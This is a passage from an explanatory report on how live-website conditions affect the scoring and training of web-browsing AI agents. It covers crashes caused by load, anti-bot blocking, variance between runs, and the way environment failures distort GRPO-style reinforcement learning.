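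The software can also match a request too early. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, the checkout page sent a preliminary order request while several address fields were still empty, and the software treated it as the final one. The recording ends while the agent is typing the street address. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to submit the order, but the recording also fits the explanation that the early match cut the attempt short.

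Because the benchmark blocks the last request, a success shows that the agent sent a correct order, but not that the shop would have accepted it. The shop might have replied that the item had just sold out or that the address was invalid.

The other requests still reach the live site. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 of them, all of types that can change server data. Of these, 57.1% came from advertising and tracking services, 41.5% were security checks and ordinary data requests, 0.7% were logins, and 0.2% were updates to baskets and sessions. A manual check of the 464 requests that looked most like submissions found none that completed an irreversible action.

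That is good evidence that the tests were safe, but an attempt could still change the site. Even at 0.7%, there were more than a thousand login requests. On Doodle, a scheduling site, the agent using Qwen 3.5 created an account just before it submitted its poll. A later attempt with the same email address might have to log in to the existing account instead, which is a different task.

### Crashes caused by the experiment's own load

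Some failures begin on the experimenter's machines. Each browser needs processor time to load pages, take screenshots and carry out clicks. Bai and colleagues could run up to two browsers per processor without crashes. They then tested 256 browsers on 64 processors, or four per processor, with two ways of ordering the work.

The simpler design puts all requests in a single queue and handles them in order of arrival. In Bai and colleagues' worked example, 180 browsers need to open a page at once, and the processors can open 60 pages per second. After one second, the first 60 browsers are ready for a screenshot, but their requests wait behind the 120 pages that have yet to load. The graphics processors that run the model sit idle until the screenshots arrive, and the same congestion returns at later steps.

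The alternative gives each type of request its own queue and lets the queues share the processors. Some screenshots are then ready while other pages are still loading, so the model can start choosing actions sooner.

In the chart by Bai and colleagues, each design had 27 crashed attempts after ten minutes, but one had 24 finished attempts and the other had 60. The 60 must belong to the design with separate queues, since they report that separate queues lowered the crash percentage. Crashes therefore fell from 53% to 31% of ended attempts because separate queues let more attempts finish in the same time. Most of the 256 browsers had neither finished nor crashed by then, so the final crash rates could be quite different.

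Running the same agent on the same sites with fewer parallel browsers would result in fewer crashes and probably a higher score. The number of parallel browsers is therefore an experimental condition, even though it isn't a property of the agent or the web.

Crashes also change which tasks the agent learns from. If every step carries the same risk, longer attempts are more likely to crash. Easy tasks in WebGym took 7.8 steps on average and hard ones 11.9. With an illustrative crash risk of 2% per step, 85% of easy attempts and 79% of hard ones would finish without a crash. WebGym trains only on successful trajectories, so every crash removes a possible example, and the remaining examples are skewed towards short tasks.

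Time limits can have a similar effect. In the example settings on WebGym's *Rollout Collection* documentation page, each attempt may last up to 20 minutes. Once 98% of a batch has finished, the software waits another 120 seconds and then ends the rest. This keeps a few slow attempts from holding up the batch, but in a batch of 1,800 it could cut off as many as 36 attempts, and slow websites would be over-represented among them.

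### Blocking

Many websites limit automated traffic by refusing connections, showing CAPTCHAs or returning pages that deny access. A large training run is likely to trigger these limits because its parallel attempts can reach a site from the same server or a few related addresses.

Training can concentrate this traffic on a few websites. WebGym can collect 1,800 trajectories with an average of 13.2 steps in 30 minutes, and about half of its training tasks are on 20 websites. If the training program draws tasks evenly, each of those sites receives about 45 attempts and 590 agent steps in half an hour, or about one step every three seconds. A single step can cause many requests.

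Bai and colleagues found that the share of blocked attempts rose during training. Their chart covers about 50,000 trajectories, with an axis marked from 2% to 12%. They attribute the blocking to frequent requests from the same server. But the agent was also changing and may have visited different pages or acted at a different pace, so the chart alone can't show how much of the rise came from the volume of traffic.

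An agent that solves 40% of tasks on accessible sites would score 39.2% with 2% of attempts blocked and 35.2% with 12% blocked. If blocking rose from 2% to 12% during training, a real improvement of four points over the same period would not show up in the training curve.

In the WebGym run that favoured harder tasks, test scores began to fall after about 36,000 to 42,000 trajectories. Overfitting explains this better than blocking does. Bai and colleagues blame overfitting because the run kept repeating a small set of hard tasks. They found no such decline when they trained only on easy tasks, although the agent should have been blocked in that run too. The test tasks also come from 1,167 websites that the agent never visited in training, so those sites had received less of its traffic. However, easy tasks are spread over more websites and may therefore have caused less blocking. Separate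 block rates for each run would help to settle the question.

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found anti-bot barriers in eight. Because the sample is small, the true share of failures with such barriers could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. Among the tasks that no model solved, barriers stopped agents on sites including Instacart, Zillow and Indeed.

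People had completed all of these tasks in the same recording environment, so the sites did not block everyone using that set-up. Zhang and colleagues observed that agents interact with pages differently from people, which may affect how often a site blocks them. If so, a site could block two agents at different rates on the same day. Blocking would then depend partly on the agent's behaviour, and only the variation that occurs with the same agent would count as environment noise.

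Whether a block ends an attempt or only lengthens it also depends on the agent's instructions and the task. WebGym instructs its agent not to attempt a CAPTCHA and to continue on another relevant website, so a blocked attempt can still earn a reward if the task does not require a particular site. In ClawBench, an agent using GLM-5 met an access barrier on Zillow and moved to another rental site. The judge failed the attempt because the task specified Zillow. The agent had also not found an apartment on the other site.

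### How a list of blocked sites changes the training tasks

Bai and colleagues use GPT-4o to recognise blocked attempts and keep a list of the sites that blocked them, which the training program avoids. WebGym's software returns a "blocked" label along with each reward. Yang and colleagues keep a similar list of sites that repeatedly fail to load or resist automated visits. They also removed tasks on unstable websites before training began.

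These lists save time and avoid sending more traffic to sites that have refused it, but they also change what the agent practises. WebGym has 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. The top 20 sites average about 7,300 tasks each, while the others average little more than one. The most frequently visited sites seem the most likely to block the agent, and losing one of them removes as many tasks as losing thousands of small sites.

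Blocking may also affect some kinds of task more than others. The sites that blocked agents in ClawBench included services for groceries, housing, jobs and car hire. If a training program drops such sites, the agent gets less practice with their search filters and long forms. Some of this practice is lost even without a list of excluded sites, because WebGym trains only on successful attempts and a site that blocks the agent produces few of them.

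When Bai and colleagues randomly removed half of the subject areas from the training set, the best test score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. They did not measure the effect of their list of blocked sites. Such a list would usually remove less than half of the subject areas, but it does not remove sites at random, and the loss could be larger for tasks that resemble the missing ones.

The list also distorts the training curve. Suppose 10% of attempts go to sites that always block the agent, and it solves 40% of the tasks on all other sites. Its overall success rate is 36%. Once the program stops visiting the blocked sites, the rate rises to 40% although the agent has learned nothing. The plotting tool described in WebGym's *Viewer* can show the crash and block rates next to the success rate, as well as how many tasks and websites the agent has seen before. If success jumps when the block rate falls,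 the agent may not have improved.

If GPT-4o misclassifies an ordinary login page as a block, the program drops a working site. In OpenWebRL, network errors at the start of an attempt can add a site to the list, so a fault in the experimenter's own network could also cause a working site to be dropped. A wrong label therefore affects all later training on that site, as well as the attempt that received it.

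### Why more parallel attempts do not average this out

Attempts that run at the same time share processors, network addresses and sometimes accounts, so they often fail together. A site that blocks an address can stop every attempt from it, and an overloaded machine can crash many browsers within a minute. Some sites buy their protection from the same company, such as Cloudflare, so a block on one site may coincide with blocks on others.

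Let q be the average share of attempts that fail for such reasons, and ρ the correlation between any two attempts in a batch. A ρ of 0 means that the failures are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that all attempts fail together or none do. For n attempts, the variance of the observed failure share is

q(1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

As the number of attempts grows, the variance approaches ρ × q(1 − q) instead of zero. The table shows the standard deviation in percentage points for q = 0.10. The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement.

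| Parallel attempts | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 16.5 |

In the last column, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 brings almost no improvement. A thousand attempts provide about as much information about the failure rate as three or four independent ones. For an agent that would otherwise solve 70% of its tasks, a standard deviation of 16.5 points in the failure share gives the score a standard deviation of about 11.5 points across batches.

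The correlation is probably stronger when the attempts all visit the same website than when they cover many unrelated ones. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, so when it trains on a live site, all the attempts in a group visit that site, often within minutes of each other. Lu and colleagues, for example, use 12 attempts per task. On their own servers, each attempt gets a separate copy of the site, but on a live site all 12 could be blocked in the same way.

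Larger batches can also raise q, because more browsers per processor can cause more crashes and more requests from one address can cause more blocking. The expected score p × (1 − q) then falls, so an experimenter who doubles the number of parallel attempts to get a more precise score may also lower the score.

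## How much do scores vary between runs, and how much of that comes from the web?

Few teams repeat a whole run on live websites, since one run can take thousands of browser sessions. Those that do usually see the total score move by a point or two, although many individual tasks switch between success and failure. The websites' share of this variation is harder to determine because the agent and the judge vary too.

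### Three runs of the same agent

*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki et al., 2026) tests whether an agent can use a person's browsing history. In one task, the agent has to find a book in the genre the user usually enjoys, and in another, the recipe the user looked at last Tuesday. The benchmark has 2,524 tasks on 317 live websites. Single-hop tasks need one website, and multi-hop tasks need two or three.

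The team ran four methods three times each, at temperature 0, with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. One method does not use the history. The other three (AWM, ReasoningBank and the team's own PACMEM) turn it into notes that the agent can look up. The table shows Qwen's average success rates in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Infer a preference, single-hop | Find a past page, single-hop | Infer a preference, multi-hop | Find a past page, multi-hop |
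|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| AWM | 27.5 ± 1.3 | 9.8 ± 1.0 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 1.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.0 ± 1.2 | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 13.5 ± 1.0 | 12.6 ± 0.9 |
| PACMEM | 54.2 ± 1.1 | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 24.9 ± 1.3 | 39.8 ± 1.4 |

The largest standard deviation for either model was 1.4 points. Some of the standard deviations could not have been much larger, because an agent without the history fails nearly every task in every run. The websites were also unusually reliable. Yang, Ki and colleagues included only sites that an automated browser could use for some time without trouble. Before each round of evaluation, their procedure replays recorded actions on the live sites to find tasks that no longer work, then repairs or drops them. Scores on a benchmark without this upkeep could well vary more between runs.

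### Similar totals, different tasks

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, examined the results behind the total scores. They ran four agents with three models on 655 WebArena tasks, three times each. One was a plain agent, and the other three learned from earlier tasks as they went. AWM records workflows, ASI writes small programs, and ReasoningBank stores short lessons.

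With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent solved 37.4%, 39.0% and 39.0% of the 187 shopping tasks in its three runs. Its results on individual tasks varied more than these totals. It solved only 27.8% of the tasks in all three runs and 46.5% in at least one, so there were 35 tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On average, any two runs disagreed on about 23 tasks, but the totals stayed close because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

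The table gives the average success rate on the shopping tasks, in percent. The brackets show the share of tasks solved in all three runs (all-of-3) and in at least one (any-of-3).

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 47.8 (42.2–54.0) | 38.5 (27.8–46.5) | 46.0 (38.5–54.0) |
| AWM | 41.2 (35.8–47.1) | 29.9 (21.4–37.4) | 41.4 (33.2–49.7) |
| ASI | 44.7 (37.4–51.3) | 33.2 (26.7–40.6) | 43.7 (36.4–52.4) |
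| ReasoningBank | 45.5 (38.5–53.5) | 26.4 (17.6–35.3) | 39.8 (34.2–47.1) |

Between 11% and 19% of the tasks had mixed results across runs, depending on the agent and model. None of this variation came from live websites, because WebArena is self-hosted. Hajimiri and colleagues also repeated any attempt they saw fail because of a network fault or browser crash, so these figures include few outright environment failures.

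### Calculating the scatter from pass@1 and pass@2

An attempt at a task with success probability p scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of one run's score over n fixed tasks is

√(E[p(1 − p)] / n)

where E is the average over the tasks. Nobody knows p for each task, but pass@1 and pass@2 together give the average. Pass@1 is E[p]. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², so pass@2 is E[1 − (1 − p)²], which equals 2E[p] − E[p²]. Rearranging gives

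E[p²] = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2

E[p(1 − p)] = pass@1 − E[p²] = pass@2 − pass@1

The within-task variance therefore equals the gain from a second attempt. An agent that always solves the same tasks gains nothing from trying again, and its score doesn't change between runs.

Kar and colleagues report both measures for Weblica-8B, an agent they trained. On Online-Mind2Web, E[p²] is 2 × 0.392 − 0.503 = 0.281, so the within-task variance is 0.392 − 0.281 = 0.111. With 300 tasks, one run has a standard deviation of √(0.111/300), or about 1.9 points. They also tested the agent on 500 tasks using synthetic websites, which were written by a coding model and run on local machines. On those tasks, the within-task variance is 0.790 − 0.706 = 0.084, and the standard deviation of one run is about 1.3 points.

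| Benchmark | Tasks | pass@1 | pass@2 | Calculated deviation of one run | Reported deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 300 | 39.2 | 50.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepShop (live) | 150 | 34.2 | 45.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Synthetic sites | 500 | 70.6 | 79.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

On WebTailBench, a third live benchmark with less common kinds of task, the reported deviation was also 0.9 points.

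The reported standard deviations are well below the calculated ones. One possible reason is chance, since each comes from only three runs. A standard deviation of 0.9 points measured from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.7 points.

A better explanation is that each repetition included more than one attempt per task. Kar and colleagues also measured pass@8, which takes eight attempts. If they averaged pass@1 over those attempts, its standard deviation would shrink by a factor of √8, to 0.7 points on Online-Mind2Web, 1.0 on DeepShop and 0.5 on the synthetic sites.

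Their results for other models support this. They tested three model sizes, each before and after training. Across these six models, the root mean square of the reported deviations was 0.55 points on Online-Mind2Web, 0.87 on DeepShop and 0.57 on the synthetic sites. The calculation with eight attempts gives 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50.

A web outage that hit many attempts in one repetition would have pushed the reported deviation above the calculated one, and the live benchmarks show no such excess. However, with only eighteen repetitions, a shared disturbance of about 0.7 points on Online-Mind2Web could still go undetected.

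Scores can vary more between runs than the formula predicts for reasons unrelated to websites. In the WebArena study, each task with mixed results over three runs adds one third to the sum of the within-task variances. For ReasoningBank with GPT-5.4-mini, the formula then predicts a standard deviation of 1.8 points on the shopping tasks. The actual scores were 21.9%, 27.8% and 29.4%, which have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. ReasoningBank carries lessons from one task to the next, so a bad lesson early in a run can spoil many later attempts. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because among twelve combinations of agent and model, at least one would show a gap this large by chance about 8% of the time.

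### Gaps between laboratories

Scores for the same agent from different laboratories can differ by far more than this scatter. Akkil and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.6% for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on their revised version of WebVoyager. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. If attempts at 535 tasks are independent and the average success rate is 68.6%, the score's standard deviation is at most 2.0 points, so random variation between runs can't explain the 18.4-point gap.

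The two evaluations differed in their tasks and rules. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to finish on a named website. OpenAI had removed some tasks but didn't say how many. Browser Use, another developer, removed 55 of the 643 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues judged many of them only difficult. An agent that solved 80% of the full set but failed all 55 of those tasks would score 87.5% with them removed.

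Akkil and colleagues also report that their human reviewers agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. This shows that clear instructions make the scoring consistent, but they did not report a second run, so it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same score again. Their results for single websites are especially uncertain. Operator solved 35% of the 35 tasks on Booking, and with so few tasks, the standard deviation of that figure could be as high as 8 points.

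### Does the scatter come from the websites or the model?

Yang, Ki and colleagues attribute the variation in their scores mainly to the live web, because they ran every model at temperature 0. This reasoning holds only if a model at temperature 0 gives the same output for the same input. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that the hardware that runs the models makes outputs vary even at a fixed temperature, and they name slow pages and server errors as another source of variation.

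The hardware matters because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and a server handling many users' requests at once may not always add them in the same order. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model writes.

In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One attempt then continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" it. In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

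At temperature 0, the standard deviations in these experiments were 1.0 to 1.8 points. In one case, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points when the temperature was lowered from 0.6 to 0. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. This is close to the 12.5% of shopping tasks on which two runs of the plain WebArena agent using GPT-5.4-mini had different results. Neither coding study used live websites.

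Live and self-hosted sites can also be roughly compared, because two of the methods in PersonaTrail, AWM and ReasoningBank, also appear in the WebArena study with Qwen3.6-27B. Their typical standard deviation was 2.0 points on WebArena's self-hosted sites, with an average of 164 tasks per website, and 1.1 points on PersonaTrail's live sites, with an average of 631 tasks per setting. Having almost four times as many tasks should roughly halve the standard deviation, so there is no obvious extra variation from the live web. But the tasks differ, and some of the live success rates were so low that they left less room for variation, so this comparison could miss a moderate contribution from the live web.

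The judge may also contribute to the variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools and images, measured this by having the judge score the same saved trajectories three times. The standard deviations were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Repeating the whole test, including the agent's attempts, gave 1.21 and 0.70. Three repetitions are too few for an exact split, and the two GPT-5.4 tests used different settings, but the judge's variation is clearly too large to ignore when the total is about one point. Yang, Ki and colleagues also use a judge, so their 1.4 points may include some of its variation.

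Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't isolate the web's effect on scores. The variation in PersonaTrail is no larger than agents produce without live websites, and the study's design can't show how much of it the websites caused.

### How large the web's share could be

Let w be the condition of a website during one visit, including its speed, its content and any block, and let p(w) be the agent's chance of success in that condition. For a single task, the within-task variance then has two parts:

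p(1 − p) = E[p(w)(1 − p(w))] + Var[p(w)]

E is an average over visits. The term with E is the randomness from the agent and the judge, which remains even when the website stays the same. Var[p(w)] is the web's contribution. Pass@1 and pass@2 give only the sum of these two terms.

Large differences between visits can contribute little to this sum. In the earlier A/B test example, one version of the site halves the agent's chance of success, but the difference between versions causes only a sixth of the variance (0.04 of 0.24).

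The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much the web contributes to the variance on Online-Mind2Web. Suppose every attempt at every task has the same probability q of ending in an environment failure, independently of other attempts. The web then contributes E[p²] × q/(1 − q), where E[p²] is the measured 0.281. For Weblica-8B, this would be 5% of the within-task variance if q were 2%, 13% if q were 5%, and 28% if q were 10%. Such failures could explain all of the within-task variance only if they ended 28% of attempts and the agent was otherwise perfectly consistent.

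Environment failures lower the average score much more than they increase the variation between runs. With q at 5%, failures would lower Weblica-8B's average score by about 2.1 points but raise the standard deviation of a single run only from 1.8 to 1.9. Stable scores are therefore not evidence that the websites are working well.

A website that blocks every visit biases the score but doesn't make it vary between runs. In PersonaTrail, CAPTCHAs and other access barriers appeared in 3% to 18% of PACMEM's failed attempts, depending on the model and type of task.

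### Studies that split the variance

Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. A value near 1 means that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails a given task. In one study, models with web search attempted each question from GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions, up to 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o was correct in 6.6% of attempts and had an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between attempts at the same question. GPT-5 was correct in 44.2% of attempts and had an ICC of 0.629.

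These figures don't separate variation caused by the agent from variation caused by the web, because σ_w² includes both. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow search service could lower the ICC just as an inconsistent model would.

The figures for Weblica-8B imply an ICC of about 0.53 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.60 on the synthetic sites. Differences between runs of the same task thus make up about 47% of the total variation on the live sites and 40% on the synthetic ones, which have no network delay, blocking or changing stock. Much of the inconsistency evidently has causes other than the live web. The seven-point gap could come from the websites, but it could also come from the tasks, which are different and harder on the live benchmark.

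*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the ICC to differences between configurations of an agent on one task, using a one-way analysis of variance. The same method would work with days in place of configurations. An experimenter would run the agent on one task several times on each of several days and check whether results from the same day are more alike than results from different days. A change in the website could cause such a pattern, but the agent's random sampling could not. An unannounced update to the model could also cause it, so the experimenter would need to rule that out by running the model on their own machines.

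Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends this to several sources at once. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that the method treats each condition of a test as a "facet" and estimates its separate effect and its interactions with the others. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses it for agents trained in a simple grid world, with training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations as facets. For a browser agent, saved versions of a website could replace the maps. The interaction between version and task would show whether a redesign hurts all tasks equally or only some, such as those that use the search filters.

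### Experiments that would separate the agent from the web

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) pairs each source of randomness in an agent with a way to control it, such as a snapshot or a recorded response for changing web pages. An experimenter could run one agent many times on a live site and equally often on a replayed copy, which returns the same responses every time. The within-task variance on the copy comes from the agent and the judge, and any additional variance on the live site comes from the web.

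Measuring the web's contribution to the variance takes many attempts. With 300 tasks and eight attempts per task on each version, the standard error of the difference in variance could be as large as 0.011, a tenth of Weblica-8B's within-task variance on Online-Mind2Web. An experiment of this size would reliably detect a web contribution of a quarter of the variance, but not one of a twentieth.

A single copy also preserves only one condition of the site. If the agent happens to be unusually consistent on that version, the experiment will overstate the web's share. Several copies from different days would reduce this problem. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) works out how to divide attempts in a similar situation, where a coding agent faces many rewritten versions of the same program. With N versions and K attempts on each, the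 variance of the average score is

σ²/N + ν/(N × K)

where σ² is the variance between versions and ν is the average variance within a version. For a fixed number of attempts, the average is most precise with one attempt on each of as many versions as possible. But one attempt per version can't show how much of the variance is σ² and how much is ν. To separate the website from the agent, an experimenter needs at least two attempts on each version, and has to accept a less precise average.

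The alternative is to hold the agent's actions fixed and let the website vary. A program repeats the same recorded clicks and text entries on the live site, and the experimenter counts how often it reaches the right page. Yang, Ki and colleagues already do something close to this to check their tasks. They repeat the recorded visits behind each task and keep the task if at least three visits still reach their final pages. Repeating recorded actions needs no calls to a language model, so doing it every hour during an evaluation would cost little and would show when websites became slow or unavailable.

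A fixed script is more fragile than an agent, though. It fails if a cookie notice covers a button, while an agent may close the notice and carry on. The script can also reach the right page without detecting that the price has changed. Its failure rate measures how much the website varies, but the effect on an agent's score may be smaller or larger.

Researchers can also remove the model's own randomness and leave everything else in place. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They combined temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, which makes a model's output independent of the other requests on the server. The table compares the average success rate with the share of tasks solved in all three runs, both in percent.

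| Model | Normal sampling: average | Normal sampling: all three runs | Deterministic: average | Deterministic: all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 12.5 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3 | 15.2 | 29.0 | 20.5 |

The two deterministic columns differ by 8 to 13 points, so something other than sampling changed between runs. A small difference in when a screenshot was taken could make runs diverge early, as they did in the coding experiments. The resulting variance would come from both the environment and the model.

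In another test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let the models sample normally and changed the look of the desktop in ways that did not affect the task. With three runs on the same desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 70.2% of tasks on average and 61.2% in all three runs, a gap of 9.0 points. When two of the three runs used altered desktops, the gap grew to 11.8 points. It grew from 12.2 to 14.5 points for GPT-5 and from 15.1 to 16.1 for Kimi 2.5. Most of each gap was therefore present even when the desktop stayed the same. However, the test covered only cosmetic changes, while a live website can also change its stock or layout, or block the agent.

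## What does this noise do to reinforcement learning?

During training, an attempt that fails because of the environment usually gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. The harm depends on which attempts are affected and how the training method uses rewards to update the model.

### A success that scores zero

Suppose a trajectory would earn r on a working website, where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An environment failure turns a success into a 0 with probability δ, while a trajectory that would have failed anyway scores 0 either way. The plain policy gradient, the simplest training method, multiplies each trajectory's reward by ∇log π(τ), the change in the model's parameters that would make trajectory τ more likely. If δ is the same for every trajectory, whatever the agent does, the average update is

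E[update] = (1 − δ) × E[r × ∇log π(τ)]

The update still points in the right direction but is smaller. With δ at 10%, it shrinks by 10%, and a slightly higher learning rate would make up for that.

A higher learning rate doesn't restore the lost precision, however. Each update is an average over a limited number of trajectories, so it contains random error. Environment failures multiply the expected update by 1 − δ but the random error only by about √(1 − δ), so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about √(1 − δ) times its former value. When δ is 10%, the ratio is about 5% lower, and training needs about 11% more trajectories for an equally precise update.

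### Failures that favour some trajectories

δ varies between real websites. If an airline's site causes 30% of otherwise successful attempts to fail and an encyclopedia causes only 2%, updates from the airline tasks shrink to 70% of their noise-free size and those from the encyclopedia tasks to 98%. The model then learns more from the reliable site, although the best way to do each task stays the same.

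If δ depends on the agent's choices, the best strategy can change too. Suppose an agent can look up a price with a shop's own search filters or on a comparison site. Without blocks, the filters would work 80% of the time and the comparison site 60%. Blocks ruin 30% of the successes with the filters and 2% of those with the comparison site. The recorded success rates are then 56.0% and 58.8%, so training favours the comparison site. This is useful if users will meet the same blocks. But if the blocks came from hundreds of training browsers sharing one address, a single user would have done better with the filters.

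Long trajectories are at a similar disadvantage. If the environment has a 1% chance of failing at each step, a trajectory of T steps avoids failure with probability 0.99^T, which is 90% for 10 steps and 74% for 30. A 10-step method that would otherwise succeed 65% of the time gets an average reward of 0.59, while a 30-step method that would succeed 78% of the time gets 0.58. Training would favour the short method even though the long one succeeds more often when the site works.

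Yang and colleagues report that the average attempt in OpenWebRL fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 over 80 training iterations. Environment failures may have contributed to this drop, but a more skilful agent also needs fewer steps. In WebGym, cutting the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30 raised the best test score from 38.2% to 42.9%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the tighter limits concentrate learning on the early, important decisions. Shorter attempts also give websites fewer chances to fail, which could explain part of the gain, but no experiment has separated the two effects.

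Training with a very low step limit can also hurt an agent's performance. In OpenWebRL, an agent trained only on attempts of up to 10 steps scored 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 57.3% on DeepShop, compared with 65.0% and 63.3% for a limit of 15 steps. If environment failures push an agent towards short trajectories, it may fail at the same kind of long task.

### One broken attempt in a group of eight

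GRPO compares each trajectory with others for the same task, so an environment failure also affects the attempts that went well. For trajectory i in a group, the advantage is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where R_i is the trajectory's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the trajectory's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, a faster training system built on WebGym, use groups of eight.

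If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. Dynamic sampling discards such a group and collects another. Suppose instead that the agent does everything right in all eight attempts, but the website causes one to fail. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the failed trajectory gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. Dynamic sampling keeps this group because its rewards differ, even though only the website caused the difference. Training then discourages the failed trajectory more strongly than it encourages any of the others, although the agent made no mistake in it.

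If each attempt has an independent δ = 5% chance of breaking, at least one breaks in 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% of groups where all eight would otherwise have succeeded. The table gives this share for other failure rates and for groups of five, the size used in OpenWebRL. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a training run.

| Failure rate δ | Groups of five with a broken attempt | Groups of eight with a broken attempt |
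|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% |
| 12% | 47% | 64% |

The rows for 2% and 12% show the low and high ends of the block rate that WebGym plotted, which rose during training. WebGym doesn't use groups, but a GRPO run under the same conditions would have had many more of these false contrasts late in training than at the start.

If failures occur at random, the penalties fall on different trajectories each time, so the false contrasts add random error to the update but cancel out on average. They do not cancel out if long trajectories or certain pages fail more often, because the −2.65 penalty then falls repeatedly on the same kinds of behaviour.

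### What dynamic sampling removes

According to Yang and colleagues, dynamic sampling removes groups dominated by environment failures or trivial tasks. It does remove a group when a complete outage makes every attempt score 0, but it keeps the group above, in which a trivial task stays in the training data because one attempt broke.

A complete outage makes all the rewards in a group equal, so the group's advantages are all 0 and it has no effect on the update, even without the filter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, also points out that such groups give no gradient. Dynamic sampling replaces them so that each update uses the same number of groups with mixed rewards.

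The replacement can make the noise worse as the agent improves. Suppose that on working sites the agent always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others with a probability of 50%. With groups of eight and δ = 5%, a quarter of the groups that pass the filter come from the tasks it always solves, and their rewards differ only because of website failures. If the agent always solves 80% of its tasks instead, the share rises to 58%. Without environment failures, it would be zero in both cases.

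The effect is the opposite on hard tasks. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. If the website causes that attempt to fail, all eight rewards are 0 and the filter discards the group. The model then loses a rare example of how to solve the task, and the loss can't be detected from the remaining data.

Experiments with wrong answer keys also suggest that dynamic sampling offers little protection. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that neither dynamic sampling nor an adaptive limit on update size outperformed ordinary GRPO on truly noisy data. This shows that dynamic sampling is not a general fix for bad rewards, but the experiments didn't measure the harm from timeouts. A wrong answer key misjudges the same question every time, whereas a website failure may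 affect only some attempts at a task.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The table compares the advantages for groups of eight.

| Recorded successes | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | Dr. GRPO: success | Dr. GRPO: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
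| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the broken attempt still gets seven times as large a push as each success, but the whole group has less influence. One way to measure a group's influence is to add up its squared advantages. Under GRPO, the sum is 8 for every mixed group, so a group with one broken attempt has as much influence as one with four real successes and four real mistakes. Under Dr. GRPO, the sum is 0.875 for the first group and 2.0 for the second. Leaving out the division therefore cuts the first group's influence to 44% of the second's. The drawback is that it does the same to a hard task with a single success.

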